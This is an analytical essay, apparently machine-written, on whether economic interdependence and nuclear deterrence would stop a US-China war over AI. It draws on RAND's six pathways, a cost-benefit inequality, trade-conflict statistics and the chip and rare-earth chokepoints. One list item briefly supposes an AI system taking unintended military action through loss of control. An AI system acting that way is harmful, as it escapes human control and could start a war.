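# Whether economic interdependence and mutually assured destruction deter great-power war over AI

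## The claim that a great-power war over AI would be irrational

Analysts of international security disagree about whether competition over artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to war between great powers, especially the United States and China. Those who fear it argue that advanced AI may bring so much economic and military power that a state falling behind would go to war rather than lose the competition. The usual reply is that no rational leader would start such a war, because it would stop trade that both sides need and might end in a nuclear exchange that neither could survive.

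The fear of a war over AI predates today's AI systems. The World Economic Forum (2018) cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the race for AI superiority "will become the ruler of the world" and Elon Musk's warning that the race is the most likely cause of a third world war. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), includes both sides of the current dispute. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, warns that unbridled competition could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict. The political scientist James Fearon counters that AI will not remove the mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons that makes invading a nuclear-armed state so dangerous.

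Even someone convinced by the reply has a reason to check it. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* accepts that under the nuclear standoff "it's in nobody's interest to start a war". But it argues that because the yearly chance of nuclear war seems fairly low now, a tenfold increase from AI could be catastrophic, while a tenfold decrease would bring a small gain.

New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes a world of three nuclear "peers", up from two in the superpower era. Nuclear weapons do not rule out all fighting. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for several days, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. The claim at issue here is only that great powers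 will not choose a major war against each other.

### Basic concepts

Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing whoever might take it that they should expect to lose more than they gain. A threat therefore deters a leader only if the leader notices and believes it.

The argument rests on two harms that war could bring, economic losses and nuclear retaliation. Two states are economically interdependent if both would lose heavily if trade, investment or supply between them stopped. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two rivals each have this capability against the other, the situation is called mutually assured destruction (MAD). One way a state could try to escape MAD is a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable its rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.

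Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most important tasks. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, at higher levels, superintelligence. They worry that it might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the owner can impose its will on every rival and keep that position. A rival that expects this might consider a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects to be weaker later. A preemptive attack responds to a strike that the attacker believes is imminent.

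*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (OscarD, 2025) starts from the puzzle that war destroys a great deal on both sides, so both should prefer a settlement. It takes its explanation from Fearon's 1995 work on why rational states fight anyway. States have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They also face commitment problems, which arise because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. OscarD thinks that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence.

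Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed containing that danger with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. Lonergan (2025) is sceptical of the premise. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, she cites their idea that a rival's progress toward superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike as an example of hype about AI and deterrence.

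### Six pathways from AI to war

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, researchers at the American research organisation RAND, listed six ways in which AI might contribute to war in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in July 2025. As RAND summarises them, they are:

- **Shifts in the balance of power.** AI gives a state large military or economic advantages, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
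- **Preventive war.** Leaders fear that a rival is about to gain such advantages and consider attacking to stop it.
- **Cheaper aggression.** AI reduces the human and material costs of fighting, which lowers the barrier to starting a war.
- **Upheaval at home.** AI disrupts the economy and society, and leaders turn public frustration outward.
- **Accidents.** An AI system takes military action that nobody intended, through malfunction or loss of control, and starts or escalates a crisis.
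- **Distorted decisions.** AI tools give leaders false or very hawkish advice.

The four researchers nonetheless judge that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management channels limit the remaining risk. All of these restraints except human oversight of AI predate the technology, so the researchers' conclusion depends on whether the restraints keep working once AI arrives.

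*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) assesses preventive war in more detail. It works through three scenarios and also finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. Much of the public worry is instead about a state that falls behind and attacks out of desperation.

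An incident from 2026 comes close to the pathway of distorted decisions. Lillis and Cohen (2026) report in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that during the US war with Iran that spring, American forces planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report said it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. An analyst had prepared the report with the help of AI and had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story rests on four anonymous sources. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Cares* that the episode could have led to war between the two countries and even to human extinction. But a boarding is far from either outcome, since China would have had to respond with force and both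 governments would then have had to keep escalating even though they could see the harm it would do.

### A motive to attack, and a failure of deterrence

Mueller, one of the four RAND researchers, makes this gap explicit in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that the AI race will increase conflict between states only if two things happen. First, AI or the competition over it must give leaders a new motive to use force, whether from insecurity, hubris, a sense of invincibility, hatred or confusion. Deterrence must then fail, meaning that they decide force is a good idea given what they believe about its consequences and risks.

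Mueller observes that discussions of AI and war often concentrate on the motive. The six pathways partly support his observation, since several describe reasons to want a war but leave open whether anyone would start one. The ship incident is also consistent with it. A false report supplied a reason to use force against a Chinese vessel, but the incident never reached the point where a leader had to weigh war with China.

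Mueller expects major wars among great powers to remain the easiest kind to deter, because they would so clearly bring heavy losses. He worries more about limited actions, which may seem safe, seem to require few resources or seem easy to conceal, and a small war can grow into a large one. He sets aside the possibility that an AI system takes control of military forces and starts a war by itself, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term. He also sets aside war by pure accident, because he finds the historical evidence against it strong.

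### The argument as an inequality

Written out in premises, the case for restraint runs as follows:

1. A war between great powers would destroy trade that both sides need.
2. It would carry a real chance of nuclear retaliation, with damage far greater than any prize.
3. Peace, even with a rival ahead in AI, is worth more to a leader than a war with those costs.
4. Leaders understand all this and choose the option they expect to be better.

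The argument's conclusion is that no leader will start the war. Its third premise, that war would be worse than what the leader expects without it, is easy to overlook. Mueller stresses that a decision to attack is a choice between war and the status quo, so showing that war is terrible is not enough.

A simple inequality puts the premises together. A leader attacks when

$$pW - T - rN > Q$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the war succeeds and $W$ is the value of the prize. The expected gain is $pW$, since a failed war is worth zero before costs. $T$ is the value of the trade that war would destroy, $r$ is the chance of nuclear retaliation, and $N$ is the damage that retaliation would do. The right side, $Q$, is the status-quo value, which is what the leader expects to have if there is no war, including future gains and losses.

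Suppose a leader gives an attack a 60 percent chance of success ($p = 0.6$) and values the prize at $W = 100$. Lost trade costs $T = 10$. Retaliation has a 10 percent chance ($r = 0.1$) and would do $N = 1000$ in damage. Peace is worth $Q = 50$. The expected value of war is then 60 − 10 − 100 = −50, compared with 50 for peace, so the leader does not attack.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the parts affect one another. The next table changes one or two of the numbers at a time.

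| Change to the base case | Value of war | Value of peace | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50 | 50 | No |
| Victory is certain ($p = 1$) | −10 | 50 | No |
| No trade to lose ($T = 0$) | −40 | 50 | No |
| No chance of retaliation ($r = 0$) | 50 | 50 | No, but only by a tie |
| Neither trade loss nor retaliation | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Peace means ruin ($Q = −100$) | −50 | −100 | Yes |

Most of the deterrence comes from the threat of retaliation. One percentage point of nuclear risk lowers this leader's expected payoff as much as the entire loss of trade, so a threat can deter even when few people expect anyone to carry it out. Mueller likewise argues that leaders are likely to take even a small chance of catastrophic loss seriously. Optimism about victory is not enough by itself to justify the attack. With everything else unchanged, the prize would have to rise from 100 to more than 267.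 Some forecasts of a decisive strategic advantage do imply a prize of roughly that size, but a prize so large for one state is usually a disaster for its rival, so it tends to affect $Q$ as well.

The calculation assumes that one person, or a government acting as one, makes the decision, that the decision-maker's aims stay stable through the crisis, that the beliefs behind $p$, $r$ and the other terms are roughly correct, and that the decision-maker counts all the costs, including those that fall on other people. The inequality leaves out ordinary battlefield losses, which would only make war less attractive.

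### How the conclusion can fail

The costs might shrink, since $T$ falls if two rivals stop depending on each other's goods, and $r$ falls if AI makes a disarming strike or a near-perfect missile defence possible. Fearon thinks such a strike and such a defence are both unlikely, because thousands of untested steps would have to go right at once and the other side can keep adding decoys, hidden weapons and other means of delivery. A state can also lower $r$ by attempting a more limited attack. Mueller is certain that there is some threshold below which a subtle or ambiguous attack carries little risk of a nuclear response, though nobody may know in advance where it lies.

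$Q$ might collapse, as in the last row of the table, where every loss from war is as large as before but the leader attacks because peace looks worse. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which strategic desperation led into a disastrous war, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel the same way. Brundage warns that a state which thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first, even if the rival's supposed breakthrough isn't real. But Chinese leaders might not see an American lead in AI as ruinous. Mueller notes that China might be content to let the Americans arrive first and then copy the technology and put it to better use, in which case $Q$ stays high and a preventive attack would be counterproductive.

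The leader might also not decide in this way at all. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that aggressors often convince themselves that victory will be quick and easy, frequently because of new technology. Its examples include Germany in 1914, the United States in Iraq in 2003 and Russia in Ukraine in 2022. AI could encourage this belief by seeming to offer a fast way to kill or cut off an enemy's leadership. This error makes the leader overestimate $p$ in the inequality, which is not enough to cause an attack in the base case. But a leader who expects the war to end before the enemy can respond will also underestimate $r$, and the two errors together are much more dangerous.

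Leaders' aims can shift as well as their beliefs. NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, an essay from July 2026, imagines a non-state group using a hacking AI to black out part of the American power grid. Hawks in Washington blame China, the president retaliates in kind, and the exchange escalates to missiles. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* replied that a false attribution to China was unlikely, and that retaliation for cyberattacks has generally stayed limited. The essay answers that this assumes a president who appoints capable intelligence staff and listens to them. It calls the assumption "rational actorism" and offers as a counterexample President Trump, whom a senior official in his administration had described as being in "revenge mode" while he bombed Iran. The record of past cyber incidents supports Joshi, but it comes from leaders who mostly behaved as the inequality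 supposes, so it is weak evidence of how a leader who doesn't would respond.

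## How trade raises the cost of war, and what the statistics show

The belief that trade prevents war is much older than nuclear deterrence. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) quotes Montesquieu's eighteenth-century claim that "the natural effect of trade is to bring about peace", and *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) traces its research to Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay on perpetual peace. The belief is mainly about $T$, the term in the inequality for the value of the trade that war would destroy. But trade can also change what states know about each other, who influences their leaders and what those leaders expect from peace.

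### The gains that war would forfeit

The British journalist Norman Angell gave the argument its best-known modern form in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He thought conquest was no longer profitable, because the wealth of an industrial country lies in credit, contracts and commerce, which an invasion disrupts. Angell called war futile rather than impossible, but many readers forgot the distinction after 1914.

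Two countries that trade can each specialise in what they make relatively well and buy the rest. Firms then build factories, sign supply contracts and arrange loans that depend on this trade. If war stops it, each country loses the gains from trade and part of what it invested to get them. Economists call this loss an opportunity cost. A leader who foresees it needs a larger gain from war, or better odds of winning, to consider an attack worthwhile.

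War reduces trade, though not always by as much as Angell's argument suggests. Martin and his co-authors found that trade between states in conflict fell more than 35 percent below the level predicted by their size, distance and other ties, and took about 17 years to return to normal. Oneal and Russett estimated a drop of 33 percent in the year after a clash with at least one military death and 26 percent the year after that, with little effect later. Most of the conflicts in both data sets were small. Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor, whose sample includes the two world wars, found a much larger fall, so in a great-power war $T$ would probably approach the full value of the trade between the belligerents.

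Even that figure can overstate $T$, because a country at war can still trade with everyone else. Martin and colleagues found no significant change in belligerents' exports to third countries and a drop of only around 5 percent in their imports. In their model, a country with many trading partners therefore has less to lose from fighting any one of them. The same model implies that globalisation makes a worldwide war less likely, because it would cut off the other partners too. A war between the United States and China would fall between a two-country war and a worldwide one, depending on how many allies and shipping routes it drew in.

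### Can a rival bargain the restraint away?

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, accept that economically linked states fight less, but deny that opportunity costs explain it. They start from Fearon's account of war as a failure of bargaining. If a rival would lose more from war, they argue, a leader can demand more from that rival without provoking a fight. The larger demand offsets the rival's greater reluctance to fight, so the risk of war does not change.

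In an example from Gartzke and colleagues, two states, A and B, are dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and taking everything. War costs A $20, and it costs B some amount between $0 and $40 that only B knows. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. A offers $30, which B accepts if its war costs are at least $20, so B fights half the time. If peace also brings each side $10 from trade, A cuts its offer to $20, which is worth $30 to B once trade is included, and B again fights half the time.

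But A can make better offers than these. If B's cost of war is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $40, A's best offer without trade is $40. B then fights only if its cost is below $10, which is a 25 percent risk. With trade, A's best offer is still $40, but it is now worth $50 to B. That is as much as B could expect from a war that cost it nothing, so the risk falls to zero. A does not offer $10 less because, if negotiations failed, it would now lose its own trade as well.

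Martin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a more general model that lets the two states choose any negotiating procedure. Escalation becomes less likely as the joint cost of war rises, and more likely as each side becomes less certain how the other would fare. So $T$ can restrain leaders who bargain hard.

### Trade as a way to show resolve

Gartzke and his co-authors think trade keeps the peace by helping states reveal private information, which Fearon lists as a cause of war. Suppose states A and B are in a dispute, and B can break off trade before A makes an offer. B wants to keep the trade if it would rather back down than fight, but if it is ready to fight, it expects to lose the trade anyway and gives up little by breaking it off now. A can therefore infer from the break that B is ready to fight and make a better offer, and the two avoid a war.

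Capital markets suit this purpose especially well because investors react quickly to political risk, and a government that depends on them cannot easily shield itself. The signal works only if governments can interrupt the exchange and the damage falls on both sides, since a state that hurts only itself proves its resolve but weakens its bargaining position.

Gartzke and colleagues illustrate the idea with two crises. In 1911, after France sent troops to the Moroccan city of Fez and Germany demanded compensation, France and Britain began withdrawing funds from German banks. A financial crisis followed in September, and in November Germany accepted a French protectorate over Morocco. In 1956, after Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, the United States began selling pounds and threatened to block British access to the International Monetary Fund. British reserves fell by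 15 percent within a month, but Britain had ordered a ceasefire the day after the selling began.

Both examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Financial pressure may have helped settle the 1911 crisis, but the same powers were at war three years later. In 1956 the United States was pressing Britain, a financially dependent ally, which may have given in because it could not bear the losses, regardless of what it learned about American resolve.

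Signalling gives a leader a more accurate idea of how a rival will respond, so it can prevent a war even if $T$ is too small to deter one. But each cut in trade made as a signal leaves less to cut later, so a government that has already cut most of its commerce with a rival has little left to signal with in a crisis.

### Who gains from peace at home

Trade also gives some groups a stake in peace. Exporters, importers, investors and their workers lose income when war closes a market, and they can lobby, fund parties or vote to prevent it. But if the leader can ignore the firms that a war ruins, the leader's $T$ may be much smaller than an economist's estimate of the damage.

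*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) is a debate over a book by the political scientist Dale Copeland. One reviewer, Benjamin Fordham, notes that the gains from trade go mainly to private businesses, so there must be some channel through which they reach policymakers. He also warns that trade can create pressure for conflict. Groups that would profit from less trade may encourage hostility toward the partner, and a state may even intervene against a third country to protect a valuable commercial relationship.

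Copeland replies that a state's domestic politics hardly ever explain its decision to start a great-power war. Fordham thinks he overlooks how leaders come to power. The Japanese officials who chose war in 1941 may not have discussed domestic pressure, but assassinations had helped to produce a group that would not compromise. Neither gives much reason to assume that commercial interests will restrain a government that no longer listens to them.

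### When dependence pushes a state towards war

The mechanisms so far mostly assume that trade will continue if peace does. Copeland's trade-expectations theory, which he set out in a 1996 article and developed in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), drops that assumption. A state that depends heavily on trade has a strong reason for peace if it expects the trade to last, but a reason to fight while it still can if it expects a rival to cut that trade off. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay on the book, presents the theory as an attempt to reconcile liberals, who think interdependence makes war costly, with realists, who see it as a vulnerability that states may try to escape by force.

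Copeland illustrates dependence with a country whose output would be 100 if it had never traded. Trade raises output to 110, but the country has specialised, so output falls to 85 if a partner later cuts it off. Liberals usually count only the gain of 10, and realists only the loss of 15 relative to the original 100. Copeland counts the full drop of 25, from 110 to 85.

Suppose, then, that $T$ is 25 for a leader who expects trade to continue. If a cut-off is coming anyway, war no longer destroys that trade, and $T$ falls to zero. $Q$ falls too, because the cut-off leaves the state weaker than rivals that keep growing and may later coerce it. The lost trade itself should not also come off $Q$, since that would count it twice. Let the additional decline cost 20, which lowers $Q$ from 50 to 30. With the earlier 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, the results are:

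| Situation | Value of war | Value of peace | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade continues, no nuclear risk | 35 | 50 | No |
| Cut-off expected, no nuclear risk | 60 | 30 | Yes |
| Trade continues, 10% nuclear risk | −65 | 50 | No |
| Cut-off expected, 10% nuclear risk | −40 | 30 | No |

Expecting trade to be cut off moves the comparison 45 points towards war, which is enough to make this leader attack in the non-nuclear case. It is not nearly enough when there is a 10 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, where the leader would attack only if $Q$ fell below −40. Copeland's theory covers 1790 to 1991, and for most of that period no state had nuclear weapons.

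Patrick Shea, another reviewer, objects that the damage from a cut-off should fade, because a country can stop specialising and return to 100. Copeland answers that a great power cares about its relative position, which is still worse if it returns to 100 after five years while three rivals have reached 115, 120 and 130. $Q$ can therefore fall even when the absolute loss is temporary, provided that leaders fear what stronger rivals will do.

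Copeland tests the theory on 40 periods of great-power crisis and war and claims support in 86.7 percent of the cases to which he applies it. McAllister and colleagues report that Fordham finds the design unconvincing. It covers crises, wars and the years before them, but leaves out great powers that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96. If trade helped keep the peace in such cases, Copeland's sample would not show it. He also never explicitly defines a great power, and counts China as one in the Opium War of 1839–42 but not in the Korean War.

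Oneal and Russett tested Copeland's theory statistically and found no support for it. They assumed that leaders expect recent trends to continue, and estimated the yearly chance of a deadly dispute for pairs of countries whose trade followed different paths over seven years. The chance was 0.58 percent with steady high trade, 0.61 percent with rising trade and 0.55 percent with falling trade, the opposite of what Copeland would predict. But the falling pair began at twice the final level and the rising pair began at zero, so the falling pair had traded much more over the period. A seven-year trend also would not show whether a leader expects an embargo next month. Copeland himself thinks that nobody can measure leaders' expectations accurately in a large data set, so his theory depends on contested readings of archives.

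In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue that a weaker state may prefer war, even while it is rising, if stronger states limit its ability to invest its resources. Their argument, whose main case is the Second World War, offers some independent support for the general idea. Under both theories, a restriction meant to slow a rival's growth, such as the current American export controls on advanced chips, can reduce the rival's $T$ and its $Q$ together.

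### What the statistical studies measured

Most statistical work on trade and conflict treats a pair of states in a given year as one observation. Researchers then test whether pairs that depend more on each other have fewer militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to full-scale war. John Oneal and Bruce Russett's influential 1997 article studied neighbouring states and pairs that included a major power from 1950 to 1985, and found that both trade and democracy reduced conflict. Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996) had already questioned whether trade reduces conflict, using data from before the Second World War, and her 2002 book again found that trade and conflict rose together.

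The four studies in the table show how much the samples and measures vary.

| Study | Sample | Measure of dependence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbieri | 14,341 observations, 1870–1938 | Importance of the partner in a state's total trade | More trade, more disputes |
| Oneal and Russett | Nearly 10,000 pairs, 1885–1992 | Trade with the partner as a share of GDP, for the less dependent state | Trade cuts deadly disputes by 32% and all disputes by 20% |
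| Gartzke and colleagues | 2,133 observations from 1951–85 | Foreign investment relative to GDP, and freedom from capital controls | More investment and openness cut disputes by 73% |
| Martin and colleagues | 223,788 observations, 1950–2000 | Imports relative to GDP, from the partner and from everyone else | Trade growth since 1970 raised the risk between close neighbours by 21% |

In Oneal and Russett's study, pairs of neighbouring countries near the top of the range of trade dependence have a 32 percent lower yearly chance of a dispute with at least one military death than pairs near the bottom (0.58 percent, compared with 0.86 percent). Their 2001 book gives a larger reduction of 43 percent for disputes of all kinds. The newer estimate is more conservative because it accounts for each pair's trade and conflicts over the previous six or seven years.

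Martin and colleagues' net figure combines two opposing effects. For states less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the estimated chance of a military conflict in 2000 was 4.46 percent a year. If trade between the two had stayed at its 1970 level, the chance would have been 4.81 percent. If their trade with the rest of the world had stayed at its 1970 level, the chance would have been 3.41 percent. More trade between neighbours lowered the risk of conflict, but more trade with other countries raised it by making the neighbours less dependent on each other.

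Other research looks beyond trade to markets more generally. Gartzke found in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states all predict fewer disputes or wars, and that they account for the effect usually credited to democracy. Han argues in *The capitalist peace revisited* that missing data and modelling flaws weaken this result. Missing data also limit the table's estimate for investment. Adding the investment and currency measures shrank the sample from 20,990 observations to 2,133, and the states that reported these figures may differ from those that did not.

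### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure dependence. A closed economy might trade only 2 percent of its output, half of it with one neighbour. That neighbour is very important by Barbieri's kind of measure, which uses shares of total trade, but fighting it would lose the country trade worth only 1 percent of GDP. Measuring trade relative to GDP comes closer to $T$, which gives some reason to prefer Oneal and Russett's approach. Martin and his co-authors add that Barbieri did not control for distance. Nearby states both trade more and fight more, so without that control trade can appear to raise the risk of war simply because neighbours trade a lot.

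Past peace is harder to control for. In 1998 Nathaniel Beck and colleagues controlled for the number of years since a pair of countries last had a dispute, and the effect of trade disappeared. Russett and Oneal (1999) responded to both Beck and Barbieri in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, using data for 1950 to 1992, and concluded that trade still reduces conflict. They have since argued that trade is partly responsible for long periods of peace, so controlling for those periods removes some of trade's effect. But when Gartzke and colleagues reran the Cold War analysis with a similar control and a stricter count of new disputes, the estimated effect of trade was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

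Causation may also run from peace to trade. Oneal and Russett address this by testing whether past trade helps predict disputes after accounting for past disputes. It does, but falling trade could still predict conflict without causing it if firms leave a country when they expect trouble. Martin and his co-authors found mixed evidence of this. In one version of their analysis, trade was already below normal in the three years before a conflict, which is partly why they used trade figures from four years earlier.

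In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny simultaneously estimated the effect of trade on conflict and the effect of conflict on trade. According to Knowt's *Trade, Conflict, and the Gravity of Liberal Peace*, a set of study notes on the dispute, they found that conflict reduces trade but that trade does not reliably reduce conflict. A later reanalysis of the same data contested this result by modelling the effects of size and distance differently. Because the finding changes with the treatment of distance, it is not a secure basis for predicting what leaders will do.

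Recent work adds evidence that politics drives trade. Fan and Wo (2025) estimate that a substantial (one-standard-deviation) improvement in two countries' geopolitical alignment raises trade between them by 20 percent over ten years. They also calculate that worsening relations reduced global trade by 7 percentage points between 1995 and 2020. *On the Time-Varying Impact of China's Bilateral Political Relations* (2023) examines China's dealings with the United States, Germany and Britain from 1960 to 2022 and finds that political relations strongly affected current-account balances, a broad measure of trade and income flows between countries.

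These findings mean that some of the peace credited to trade is probably due to the good relations that encouraged the trade, though they don't rule out an effect of trade itself. They also suggest that $T$ is least dependable when it matters most, because trade tends to shrink as two rivals grow more hostile.

### From minor disputes to great-power war

A militarized dispute can be very minor. When Peru's navy seized American fishing boats in waters that Peru claimed, the standard data set recorded a use of force, level four on a five-point scale. Oneal and Russett cite this as a case with little risk of armed conflict, which is why they analyse deadly disputes separately. But a dispute with even one military death counts as deadly. Barbieri's sample contains 270 disputes and only 14 wars. Oneal and Russett include only the first year of each world war, largely because trade records for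 the later years are patchy.

Some evidence suggests that trade matters at least as much in serious conflicts. Oneal and Russett estimate a larger effect for deadly disputes than for all disputes. When Martin and colleagues count only wars with more than 1,000 military deaths, their coefficient for trade between the two states roughly triples, but it becomes much less precise and is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. Hardly any of the wars since 1950 set great powers directly against each other, so even this check is mostly about other states.

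Their attempt to isolate cause and effect has even less to do with great powers. It relies partly on tariff preferences that Europe gave to poor countries, which changed those countries' trade for reasons unrelated to their quarrels with one another. To keep the test clean, the researchers dropped the United States, Japan, the members of the European Union and other states that had granted such preferences. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only China and Russia remained.

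Another difficulty is that Martin and his co-authors find extremely small effects for states more than 2,000 kilometres apart, and Washington is roughly 11,000 kilometres from Beijing. They think this is because distant states have fewer disputes for trade to calm. The United States and China already have serious disputes, so trade may matter more to them than to most distant pairs, but the study doesn't estimate how much more. It is also hard to separate the effect of trade on great powers from that of nuclear weapons in the Cold War data, since nuclear weapons arrived just as most of the samples begin.

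Gartzke and colleagues expect the threat of economic loss to deter mainly minor contests, where the loss can exceed anything a state might win. In the inequality, a trade loss of 10 outweighs an expected gain of 8 from a fishing dispute, but it would barely affect a leader who expected to gain several hundred from a decisive lead in AI.

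## Trade, chips and minerals between the United States and China

Direct trade between the United States and China is small relative to either economy and shrinking. According to official US statistics, their trade in goods fell 29 percent, from about $582 billion in 2024 to about $415 billion in 2025, a year of steep tariffs. The 2025 total was roughly 1.4 percent of American GDP and 2 percent of Chinese GDP.

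Trade between the United States and China seems to have stayed low in 2026. TrendForce's *United States* (2026), a note on official quarterly data, gives an American goods deficit with China of $41.6 billion for the second quarter. At that rate, the deficit for the year would be $166 billion, compared with $202 billion in 2025 and $295 billion in 2024. The deficit is only a rough guide to total trade between the two countries, because it measures the gap between imports and exports. But American trade with the world as a whole has grown. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026), exports in the first seven months of the year were 12 percent higher than a year earlier, and imports were 1.9 percent higher. Martin and his co-authors worried about this pattern because it leaves two rivals less dependent on each other.

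But the direct trade figures understate what a war would destroy. TrendForce attributes the decline partly to supply chains moving to Southeast Asia and Mexico, and many of the goods that now come from those places contain Chinese parts. A laptop assembled in Vietnam counts as a Vietnamese export, but the factory would have to stop production if parts stopped arriving from China.

Price is also a poor guide to importance. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and the US Geological Survey valued American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals at only about $170 million in 2024. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and the International Energy Agency's figure for 2024 is similar. Two of the metals, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets used in electric vehicles,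 wind turbines and missiles. A car plant that runs out of magnets loses the value of the cars it can't build, which far exceeds the price of the metal. So $T$ should include the lost output, which depends on how long the interruption lasts, how much firms have stored and whether they can find a substitute.

Production of advanced chips is even more concentrated. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips, and South Korea had the rest. New plants in the United States have since reduced Taiwan's share somewhat. But the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) still makes nearly all of the chips that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sells for training large models.

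### Chokepoints as weapons

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in 2019 how states turn such concentration into power, which they call weaponized interdependence. Networks of finance, data and supply tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut a rival out, and Farrell and Newman call shutting a rival out the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The United States and Europe had Iranian banks cut off from it.

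The United States and China can both use export controls to restrict goods they don't make themselves. The United States can restrict chips made in Taiwan because their design and manufacture rely on American technology, and China can restrict magnets made elsewhere because the metals in them are usually refined in China.

Using a chokepoint also weakens it, because it gives the targeted country a reason to find another supplier or build its own industry, even at a price that was not worth paying before. Such a shift can take a long time. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and reduced its use of the metals, but a decade later it still bought around 60 percent of its supply from China, down from about 90 percent.

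The effect on the inequality depends on whether a state threatens to use its leverage or has already used it. A threat to cut off supplies in a war adds to $T$, because the rival would lose something it now has. Carrying out the threat in peacetime removes that restraint and can lower both $T$ and $Q$, as Copeland's trade-expectations theory predicts.

### What happened when both sides used their leverage

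The two countries have repeatedly used tariffs and export controls to put pressure on each other since early 2025. In April, President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in steps to 145 percent. China raised its own to 125 percent and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries had to stop some production because they lacked magnets or parts containing them. The governments agreed in May to cut the tariffs. After further talks in June, China promised to approve more rare-earth exports, and the United States lifted new restrictions on chip-design software.

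A second round began at the end of September 2025, when the United States issued its Affiliates Rule. The rule extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own at least half of. China responded on 9 October with its broadest mineral controls yet. According to Global Rift, these added more elements to the controlled list and for the first time covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, a method Washington had long used for semiconductors. Trump threatened another 100 percent tariff. Then he and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each government suspended its new measures for a year. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) stayed the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026.

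The truce has held since then, but only through short extensions. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that it would run until 10 January 2027. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but falling short on other farm products. The two governments then extended their suspensions of individual measures, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports for the Affiliates Rule and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports for the mineral controls of October 2025.

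| Restriction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US licences for advanced AI chips sold to China | In force, with case-by-case review for some chips |
| US limits on AI chips for third-party data centres abroad | Issued on 16 November 2026 |
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | In force since April 2025 |
| Chinese mineral controls of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
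| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |

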